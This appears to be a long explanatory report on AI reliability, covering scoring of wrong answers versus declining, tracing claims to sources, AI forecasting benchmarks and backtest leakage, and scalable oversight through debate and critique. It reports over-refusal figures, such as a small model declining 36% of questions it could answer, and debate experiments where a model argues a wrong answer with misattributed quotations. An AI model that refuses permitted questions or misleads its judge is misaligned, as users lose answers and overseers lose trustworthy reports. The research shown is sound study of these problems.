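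*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a mathematical proof that no language model can avoid false answers on every possible input, but the proof doesn't establish how common they must be on ordinary questions. The paper also cites evidence that larger models can judge fairly well whether they know the answer to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Developers could use that ability to train models to decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong.

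### What a model gains and loses by declining

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, takes away *k* points for a wrong one, and gives 0 for declining. A model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average by answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). If *k* is 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. A wrong answer about a drug dose might do nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, so *k* would be 9 and the model should answer when it is more than 90% sure.

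The company Artificial Analysis (2025) runs a test of 6,000 factual questions called AA-Omniscience, which sets *k* at 1 and reports scores from −100 to 100. Its "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, and not among all questions. Combining it with the accuracy figures in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives these approximate results:

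| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered equally many questions correctly, but Grok 4 scored higher because it declined to answer more often. Claude 4.5 Haiku got less than half as many right as GPT-5 and still scored higher. Answering more questions correctly also raises the score. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in November 2025 with 53% accuracy, even though it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 88% of the questions it didn't get right, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

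A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon led a revised version of the test with 54 points, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). That score means it answered at most 23% of the questions incorrectly.

When a model declines questions, users lose answers it could have given. In *Know2Guess* (2026), a small model called Qwen3-8B never guessed at a question it should have declined, but it also declined 36% of those it should have answered. The trade-off varies between models. Another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, declined 92% of the questions it should have declined and only 6% of those it should have answered. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 Mini each declined about half the questions in *KGHaluBench* (2026), which suggests that a model that declines this often should at least tell users where to find reliable information. Nahar and colleagues found that users tend to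 prefer a false answer to none, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid refusals. In the EBU and BBC study, assistants refused only 0.5% of questions.

### Tracing claims to their origin

Even if every citation in an answer is accurate, the reader can't tell from the list how much evidence there is. Suppose the magnesium search finds five articles, all of which report that the tablets help people sleep:

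| Article | Where it got the claim |
|---|---|
| Newspaper story | A university press release about a trial |
| Health website | The newspaper story |
| Supplement shop's blog | The health website |
| Magazine feature | An interview with the scientist who ran the trial |
| Online encyclopedia entry | The newspaper story and the magazine feature |

All five articles go back to the same trial, which had 46 participants. Suppose a positive trial is three times as likely if magnesium works as if it doesn't, and the user starts out undecided, at odds of 1 to 1. The trial moves the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If the user mistakes the articles for five independent trials, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 243 to 1, which is more than 99%. But once the trial had come out positive, the articles would have read the same whether or not magnesium works, so they add no evidence beyond the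 trial itself. A second positive trial, by another team with other patients, would raise the probability to 90%.

Provenance tracing would let a tool detect this automatically. In Forethought's sketch of the design, the software breaks documents into single claims and marks each as original or borrowed, and as fact or opinion. It follows the citations to build a tree, and estimates likely links where an author gives no source. It then scores each claim by the quality of the sources at each level, allowing for conflicts of interest and for circular citations, where two sources rest on each other. A public database would store the results, and people could endorse or dispute each link.

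Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier to building such a system, but the practical barriers are considerable. Each step relies on a language model, so errors can build up along a chain. Tracing everything would be expensive, and the system is most useful once it covers a lot. Readers will also disagree about which sources are credible, even where they agree about who cited whom. Some chains can't be followed to the end. For example, Gemini's answer about Musk cited a Wikipedia page, which attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a newspaper article behind a paywall. Forethought also proposes a smaller tool, a button that shows a claim beside the passage it cites. This alone would catch many of the errors that Onweller and colleagues counted.

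### Planted and low-quality pages

Someone who wants AI assistants to repeat a false claim can publish it on many websites where the assistants' searches may find it. A tool that treats each page as independent confirmation is especially easy to fool.

The available figures show how often assistants use sources that would make this possible, but not how often anyone succeeds. Forum AI found that chatbots cited state-controlled media, such as Russia's RT and China's Global Times, in 35% of answers about foreign policy, and ChatGPT did so in 51%. Some of those citations may be reasonable, since a state newspaper is a good source for what its government wants people to believe. In the study by Rao and colleagues, 18% of the web addresses that GPT-5.1 cited were on Reddit, a discussion site where anyone can post, compared with under 1% for the other models. NewsGuard, a company that rates news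 sites, found that chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions in August 2024 but none a year later, as they began using web search. It saw this as one cause of a rise in false answers, according to the EBU and BBC.

One defence is to limit searches to vetted publishers. This keeps out most planted pages, but it also excludes good sources that aren't on the list. A model can still misread what it finds. Graders for the EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers, even though the questions had steered assistants towards public broadcasters.

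Provenance tracing can show that a hundred copies of a planted story come from one source, but a careful propagandist could make each page look like an original report. A research tool would then have to judge each page by who published it and whether it rests on an observation that someone else could check. Forethought would give little weight to AI outputs that don't provide sources, and the same rule would suit anonymous pages. If nothing better supports the claim, the tool should decline to confirm it.

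## Forecasting events with AI

An AI system can't look up the result of next month's election, so it can only answer a question about it with a probability. Most of the work of forecasting is still research, and the system can make all the usual mistakes in reading its sources. But once the votes are counted, anyone can score the forecast against the result.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Alexander (2026) describes using one of these systems, made by FutureSearch. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and Alexander asked the system how likely these infections were to halve in the US by 2040. It sent several sub-agents to research parts of the question. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (someone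 with a proven record as one of the most accurate forecasters of world events) gave 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three may have relied on the same evidence, and nobody can check the answer until 2040.

### From a question to a probability

Most AI forecasters follow the same series of steps to answer a question. The fullest account of how much each step helps is Metaculus's synthesis of 11 analyses it ran between October 2024 and May 2026. Many of its figures come from a survey of developers whose bots competed in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament. Only 39 developers replied, 29 of them prize winners. With so few developers and so many bot features to compare, some of the correlations are probably due to chance.

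Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Its "peer score" compares the forecaster's result with those of others on the same question. On a yes-or-no question, a one-point lead means the forecaster gave the correct answer a probability about 1% higher in relative terms, such as 50.5% instead of 50%.

The procedure starts with writing a question that can be resolved, meaning that people who look at the facts later will agree on the answer. "Will the project to end colds succeed?" is too vague. "Will OpenAI file to sell shares to the public before 15 March 2026?" is close to a question that Metaculus used. Metaculus staff write the tournament questions, so this report has little evidence on how well AI can write them. Good Judgment, which sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, describes trial runs in *What ForecastBench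 Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. In those runs, AI systems wrote questions that depended on nonexistent data or had ambiguous criteria. Bots can also misread a well-written question. Metaculus found that some treated open questions as already settled and gave near-certain answers, and it advises developers to add an explicit check for this.

The system then searches, reads what it finds, and searches again for whatever is still missing. Metaculus rates the evidence for repeated searching as strong. In tests by its makers, a system called AIA Forecaster did better with repeated searching than with a single round, and removing search made its Brier score 3.6 times worse. Prize winners in the survey used an average of 1.75 research services, compared with 1.00 for other developers, though no single service gave a consistent advantage. After a later survey, in spring 2026, Metaculus advised developers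 to work more on research features, such as reading web pages reliably, than on reasoning features.

The next step is to find a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. A forecaster who wants to know whether a coalition government will fall within a year might start from the share of such governments that did, then adjust for what is unusual about this one. Among the prize winners, 40% of the top 15 calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half. About a third of winners also looked up similar questions that had already resolved, which none of the other developers did. Metaculus encourages similar reasoning in the prompt for its own bots, printed in its results for spring 2026. It asks the model for the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, and a scenario for each answer, and reminds it that the world usually changes slowly.

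The harness runs these steps several times, preferably with models from different companies, because they are less likely to make the same mistakes. In the first four tournaments, the choice of model mattered more than anything else a developer did, and simple bots that made one request to a leading model finished in the top five. By autumn 2025 nearly everyone used a leading model, and differences between harnesses became visible in the results. Winners made about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the others. Metaculus recommends combining three to seven forecasts. Asking one model to answer as several personalities brought little or no improvement.

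The usual way to combine forecasts is to take the median. If three runs give 0.62, 0.70 and 0.98, the median is 0.70, even if the last run gave 0.98 because it misread the question. Adding forecasters helps only if they are good. In spring 2026, teams of two to ten bots all did about equally well against human professionals, but larger teams, which included weaker bots, did worse.

Recalibration corrects a bot's habitual over- or underconfidence. The standard method is logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling. The developer converts each probability *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), multiplies by a slope, adds a shift, and converts back. The slope and shift come from earlier forecasts whose outcomes are known. With a slope of 1.3 and no shift, a forecast of 0.70 changes as follows:

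1. The odds are 0.70/0.30 = 2.33, and their logarithm is 0.847.
2. Multiplying by 1.3 gives 1.101.
3. The new odds are e^1.101 = 3.01, so the new probability is 3.01/4.01, or about 0.75.

The same slope moves 0.90 to about 0.95 and 0.30 to 0.25, and leaves 0.50 unchanged. It suits a bot that has been too cautious, such as one whose 70% forecasts came true about 75% of the time. An overconfident bot needs a slope below 1. The gain is usually small. Correcting 0.70 to 0.75 improves the expected Brier score by 0.05², or 0.0025. Metaculus found an average improvement of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, equivalent to correcting forecasts that were all off by about 13 percentage points.

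The last step is to cap extreme forecasts, for example by never going above 95% or below 5%. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, raising a forecast from 95% to 99% gains about 4 points if the event happens and loses about 161 if it doesn't. The change improves the average score only if such forecasts are right more than about 97.5% of the time, so one misread date in every forty questions would cancel the benefit. Of the top 15 winners in the survey, 47% used a cap, compared with 29% of the bottom half.

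The five best harnesses in autumn 2025 beat the same models without a harness by 5 to 11 points per question. Leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that a good harness is worth about nine months of model progress. Ordinary bugs can lower a bot's score by as much. One well-known open-source bot lost 80 points on a single question by confusing units, and about 150 points by missing ten questions.

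### How accurate the forecasts are

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, the only benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series, such as share prices, and half from prediction platforms. In October 2025 the superforecasters still led with a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, was the first publicly named one to rank above the superforecasters on the questions from prediction platforms. FRI points out that the margins of error overlap a good deal, so the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

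On 5 September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a four-month contest with hundreds of entrants. No AI had won it before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars' worth of data and computing. It beat entries from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

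The third test is FutureEval, in which Metaculus compares a team of professional forecasters (its "Pros") with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December, reports that ten Pros beat the bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Earlier gaps were much larger:

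| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The best individual people still forecast slightly better than the best individual bots. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in summer 2026, down from nine of ten in spring. Wilson also found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a buyer who picks an AI forecaster at random should expect it to do much worse than these headline results.

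The three tests give slightly different answers because they ask different things of different people:

| | ForecastBench | Metaculus Cup | FutureEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human side | Median forecast of superforecasters, from July 2024 | Whoever enters | Team of ten Pros |
| Questions | Yes-or-no, many from data series | Topical events over about four months | Yes-or-no, multiple-choice and numerical, written by staff |
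| Changing a forecast later | Not for the superforecasters | Rewarded | Not required |

In the Cup, the forecasters who stay closest to the truth for longest get the most points. This favours a program that can check the news on every question every day, and many of the people it beats are not professionals. ForecastBench has far more questions, but the people and the AI systems answered different ones. FutureEval is the fairest of the three comparisons because both sides answer the same questions and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. However, its spring results rested on only 99 shared questions, and Metaculus calculated that they were compatible with anything from a Pro lead of about 5 points to a bot lead of about 2.

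This evidence suggests that the best AI systems are now about as accurate as top human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. FRI planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, which would give ForecastBench an up-to-date comparison, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

### Disputes over the ForecastBench result

A week after FRI announced parity, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that ForecastBench compares constantly improving AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters worked mostly alone and under time pressure, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and update their forecasts. Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams were more accurate than individuals. FRI uses a statistical adjustment to compare scores on different questions, and acknowledges that this becomes less reliable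 over time. AI developers have also learned since 2024 which data series the questions come from.

These criticisms of ForecastBench are sound, but they weaken the wider claim that AI has caught up less, because the Pros in FutureEval make fresh forecasts each season. Good Judgment cited the Pros' large lead as evidence for its view, but that lead had almost disappeared in the two 2026 tournaments. ForecastBench also puts AI at a disadvantage. As one commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out, it compares a single AI system with the median of a group of superforecasters, and a group's median is usually more accurate than any one member.

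Another objection is that a system can score quite well on the questions from prediction platforms by copying the market price. ForecastBench gives forecasters the price from ten days before the forecast is due. FRI itself found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices, and that the model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what copying would earn. ForecastBench reports a "Brier Index", which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. The August 2026 figures for market questions were:

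| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| FRI's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| FRI's own test models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Submitting the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

FRI's test models did so badly without the market price partly because they had no access to news. But most systems with better tools also failed to improve on the market price. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. Dominus found none that was clearly more accurate after correcting for the number of comparisons. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would have counted as significantly more accurate than the market if tested alone.

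So the objection holds for most of the leaderboard, but it doesn't distinguish the best AI from the best people, who also saw the price. Copying can't explain the FutureEval results either, because the Pros' forecasts were hidden. The objection does mean that someone who wants a forecast on a question with an active market will usually do as well by looking up the price. The same seems to be true of football. In a live test during the 2026 World Cup, AI systems did somewhat better than the human crowd, but both did worse than the betting odds, according to The Scientist's *AI and Humans Duel to Predict World Cup Outcomes* (2026).

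Trading profits would be better evidence of independent skill, because a trader profits only where the price is wrong. FutureSearch reported that its AI had gained 6% since June on the $100,000 it was betting on the prediction market Kalshi, and one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. But people mostly hear about the winners, and without the records of everyone who tried the same thing, it is hard to tell how much of these gains was luck.

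### Leakage in tests on past events

In all three tests above, forecasters predicted events that had not yet happened. Developers can't wait months for every result, so they also run backtests, in which a system "forecasts" past events using only information from before they happened. The danger is leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the system anyway.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the most common safeguard, a search engine's date filter, in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, searched for pages dated before each question opened, and had a language model check about 100 pages per question for later information. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

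The information got through in several ways. A database of missile tests, first published in 2017, had been updated with launches up to 2023. An old article about North Korea had a sidebar linking to a new one about a launch in December 2023. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Missing information can also be a clue. The model could infer that there had been no war between the US and Iran from a timeline of their conflict that ran to 2025 and didn't list one.

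The researchers then gave a model different sets of pages for 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained strong leaks. In this test, nearly all of the apparent benefit of searching came from leakage. The same model judged the pages and made the forecasts, so it could have made the same reading errors in both tasks. However, its judgments of the pages agreed well with those of human annotators.

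Better filters help keep later information from leaking into search results. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) applies a date filter, uses a language model to check each page for later information, limits the dates its other tools can reach, and blocks the websites that settle the questions. Some leaks are still likely. An audit in *OracleProto* (2026) found leaks in 1.37% of 10,000 filtered search results. If leaks were spread at random, a system that read 50 results per question would encounter at least one on about half of its questions. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would lower the share of questions affected.

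A model may also remember the outcome from its training. Telling it to ignore what it knows doesn't work. Metaculus cites a study in which Brier scores differed by 52% between models that pretended not to know an outcome and models that really didn't know it. Testers therefore have to use events that happened after the model's training data ends. The stated end date may be wrong, so *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) looked for a sudden change in accuracy at that date. It found none in the leading models it tested, though the method could miss small leaks.

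For these reasons, Metaculus distrusts claims of superforecaster-level accuracy based on backtests. In one backtest of 177 past questions, a model scored 0.0934 against the human crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better), but another researcher could not reproduce the result with different questions. Backtests with strict cut-off dates can still guide development, and some systems built that way have since done well in live contests, but buyers should ask for the live results.

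### Conditional and causal forecasts

Decision-makers often want to know what will happen if they take a particular action. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs, such as a stock-market crash if the Democrats win the next election. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer such forecasts, but it isn't clear how accurate they are. When FRI tested AI systems in about late 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to a November 2026 post on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. FRI's researchers thought that AI was improving gradually but still behind top superforecasters, and they expected a better measurement within months.

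Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show whether one event causes the other. Suppose a recession is more likely if the Democrats win. Their policies might cause recessions, or an economy that is already weakening might make voters turn to them. A causal forecast has to separate these two explanations. One approach is to include the other factors in the forecast, so that the only difference between two scenarios is who wins. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team to forecast but not for an AI system. At least one company does something like this, though nobody has published a study of how well it works.

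Such a study is difficult because history happens only once. If a Democrat wins an election, nobody can observe how the economy would have done under a Republican. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and go to war. The AI forecaster receives a report on a game at turn 60 and answers questions about later turns, such as how many cities a civilisation will have at turn 240. To test causal forecasts, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing in the copy, and run both versions. In their pilots, they switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury.

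Lee and colleagues also checked whether models were reacting to the change of government or only to the word "if". Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score hardly moved when a question had conditional wording but no real change (0.165, compared with 0.169). With the real change of government, it rose to 0.360. They conclude that wording alone doesn't explain the models' responses, but they present the pilots as demonstrations. Freeciv also has fixed rules and simple computer opponents, so a model that can predict the effect of a new government in the game may not be able to do so for a real country.

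### Long-range forecasts and forecasts of AI progress

Nobody has yet shown that AI can forecast well over years or decades. Good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough, and researchers don't want to wait decades for results. The game gives some early evidence. For the nine models that Lee and colleagues compared most closely, the average Brier score worsened from 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead, and the error on numerical questions became almost five times as large. A related analysis suggests that models don't widen their ranges enough at longer horizons. At the longest horizons, about half of the treasuries fell short of a level that the model had given them a 90% chance of reaching.

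Forethought's idea of training a model only on older data could also help test long-range forecasting. A model trained on no text from after 1990, for instance, could make 25-year forecasts that researchers could score immediately. Its training data would have to exclude all later information, since telling a model to ignore what it has learned doesn't work. That is hard to guarantee, because archives contain later editions and wrongly dated documents. There is also much less old text to train on, which could weaken the model. If its forecasts were poor, researchers would have to work out whether the cause was the distance in time or the weakness of the model.

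In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks to humanity. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 shorter-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025. This result gives no reason to trust either group's long-range forecasts over the other's.

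Good forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, even over short periods. Astral Codex Ten gives an example from summer 2026, when leading human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year at only 5%. Superforecasters also underestimated AI's progress at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in an FRI survey published in February 2026, their median date for AI to beat them on ForecastBench was 2028. AI had at least matched them by July. Many of them had added that the benchmark's design would be a major reason for any early AI win.

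One explanation is bad luck, which looks worse than it is because advances in different AI abilities tend to come together. A long list of failed forecasts may therefore amount to a single mistake. The other explanation is that forecasters usually start from a historical rate and adjust it slightly, which works badly when the rate itself is rising. The ForecastBench case gives this some support, because extending the trend in past scores had pointed to parity in November 2026, a much closer estimate than the superforecasters'. FRI's researchers said that asking an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress doesn't fix the problem, because it raises all its estimates without working out what else would follow. Anyone who uses these tools to plan AI policy should therefore allow for faster progress than the tools predict.

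It is also unclear how much more accurate forecasts can get on any subject. A 2010 study found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues, which might mean that most of what remains is unpredictable. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports leagues deliberately keep results uncertain, and puts the chance that AI will forecast far better than top humans at about 70%.

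### Forecasting with AI help, and who uses it

In an experiment with 991 people, those given an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo forecast 24–28% more accurately, according to Metaculus's synthesis. That model is now very old. A current one would help more, but might leave less for the person to add.

Professional forecasters already use AI, mainly for research. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, estimates that a model can do in half an hour what would take a human forecaster a week. To answer questions in the Metaculus Cup, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, also finds that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident and miss connections that people would make. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, treats the company's AI as another colleague whose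 opinion can improve a forecast. Good Judgment uses AI to write questions and reports but keeps people involved in all client work. It says AI hasn't matched its superforecasters in that work, though it admits the sample is small.

The main reason to expect wider use of AI forecasting is its low cost. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch takes about ten minutes and charges a few dollars. Start-ups already sell AI forecasts to hedge funds and governments. Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, publishes forecasts by Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community, and includes the AI systems' reasoning (*July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales*, 2026).

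There is much less evidence that any of these customers make better decisions as a result. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) develops a way to combine AI forecasts with existing ones, but warns that the gains in accuracy may not lead to better decisions. A single probability is often of little use to a minister or manager, who, as de Neufville argues, also needs to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less so. AI can easily produce those explanations for every option under discussion, but they depend on conditional and causal forecasts, whose accuracy researchers have only begun to measure.

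## Getting reliable answers to questions people cannot check

A minister can check an AI's forecast by waiting to see what happens, but waiting won't settle which of two immigration policies would do more good. The AI may know far more about the subject than the minister, who may not be able to judge its explanation any better than its answer. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of how people can supervise an AI system that knows more, or reasons better, than they do. The main proposals are debate, critique by a second model, and splitting an argument into parts that a person can spot-check, all of which give the judge an easier task than answering the original question.

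### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game with these steps:

1. Two AI systems see the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements for their own answer or against the other one.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses.

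Developers would use the game mainly in training. A system trained through many debates could then answer questions directly, though a tool can also show the debate to its user.

Suppose someone asks two AI systems where to go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The person only has to judge this last point in dispute, rather than compare every destination. A system that opens with a poor suggestion will lose to an opponent that names a better one, so each system's best strategy is to start with the best destination it knows.

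Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues state this as their central claim and say only experiments can show where it holds. The reasoning is that a liar has to defend a false story against anything the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw the judge can recognise.

Debate suits questions with competing answers, where each side has evidence to show. It takes a lot of the judge's time, so it makes most sense for training or for high-stakes decisions.

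### Critique by a second model

Critique is a procedure that uses fewer resources. One model answers the question, and a second model, the critic, assesses whether the answer is right and explains why. The judge then checks any objection and rules on the answer. Critique is a good choice when the judge can see the whole answer and can confirm a fault once it is pointed out. For example, a judge who would miss a subtle bug in a long program can still run the program on an input that the critic predicts will break it. The judge needs to run this test because critics sometimes report problems that don't exist.

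### Splitting an argument into parts

If an argument has 20 steps and one is false, a person who checks five steps at random has only a 25% chance of finding it. An opponent who knows where the fault lies can direct the person to the right step. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers, and a small case shows how it works. System A says that there are 26 primes up to 100. There are 25, but A has wrongly included 91. System B disputes the total, so A must give a count for each half of the range, and B picks the half that is wrong:

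| Range in dispute | A's counts | Half that B challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 2 in 89–94, 1 in 95–100 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 in 89–91, 0 in 92–94 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 1 in 89–90, 1 in 91 | 91 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up, and then that 91 is 7 × 13. A range of a million numbers would need only about 20 splits. The method suits calculations and long investigations whose parts a person could check one by one. It works much less well for judgments about a whole, such as whether a novel is any good.

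Irving and colleagues also describe the power of debate mathematically. Let *H* be the judge's verdict on question *q*, where 1 means that A wins. If only A speaks, A needs an argument *x* that the judge can check unaided, so that *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1. If B can reply, A needs an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every possible reply *y*. Each extra round adds another "there is an argument" or "for every reply" to the condition. With enough rounds, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes finding perfect moves in Go with a limit on turns.

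That result, which Irving and colleagues call an analogy, assumes debaters who never miss a good move. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theorists should focus on what an AI can learn from debate, because training may not produce an answer even if a judge can certify it.

### A dispute settled by a quotation

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text exactly.

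One question was about the role of a character called Teena. The debaters agreed that she was Eddie's friend and neighbour and went on a hike with him. One said the pair had looked for uranium, found nothing and eaten lunch. The other said Eddie had taught her about isotopes on the hike, and supported this with a genuine quotation in which Eddie explains them.

The first debater replied that the explanation comes later, over dinner, and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. The judge correctly chose the first answer, with 85% confidence. A check for invented quotations would not have caught the error, because the misleading quotation was real. The judge needed a debater who knew where in the story the quotation came from.

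The same procedure failed on a question about why a character called Paul was in Tangier. The debater arguing for the wrong answer quoted a real line but attributed it to the wrong speaker. The honest debater objected, but kept repeating one quotation instead of quoting the lines that would have shown who was speaking. The judge narrowly chose the wrong answer.

### Early experiments

Irving and colleagues ran the first test of debate, in which two programs argued about a handwritten digit by revealing one pixel at a time to a simple judge program. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

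Most later work compared debate with a single adviser, a setup that researchers call "consultancy". One model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask it questions. In the experiment with hidden stories, judges chose between two answers:

| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

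Khan and colleagues also selected the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness, without using the right answers. With this selection, the model judge was more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. This is some evidence for the central claim, because extra skill helped the honest side more when there was an opponent.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had found a similar benefit with human debaters, many of them from a university debating team. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% with a single human adviser. When GPT-4 argued instead, debate (78%) was no better than a single adviser (80%). GPT-4 used little evidence, often repeated quotations and was bad at defending wrong answers, so judges had less need of an opponent to challenge it.

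These experiments may exaggerate the benefit of debate in two ways. First, they compare debate with an adviser who must defend the wrong answer half the time, whereas an ordinary assistant is right more often than that. Second, when only the debaters can read the story, debate can help just by giving the judge passages that the judge lacks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too.

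### Trials on contested claims

The judges of the science-fiction stories had no prior opinions about them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people had strong ones. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged whether specific claims were true before and after hearing from GPT-4o. The AI had access to relevant sources. The share of correct judgments changed as follows:

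| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. The paper's headline figure of 15.2 points for mainstream judges is debate's lead over the adviser, and about half of it is because the adviser made these judges worse. Among sceptics, debate's lead of 4.7 points could easily have been chance. Calibration was also better with debate than with the adviser, with Brier scores of 0.231 and 0.335 respectively.

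*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, with 507 people across five experiments. Each participant judged only one dispute, about a little-known development in science or technology, and the researchers arranged for about half to start with a false general belief about the topic. Debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

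About half of this gain would have occurred even if everyone had ignored the debate and guessed at random, because the debate group started below 50%. Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When groups voted after the debate, giving more weight to confident members, they were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before it. Discussing the debate with each other did not improve their accuracy further.

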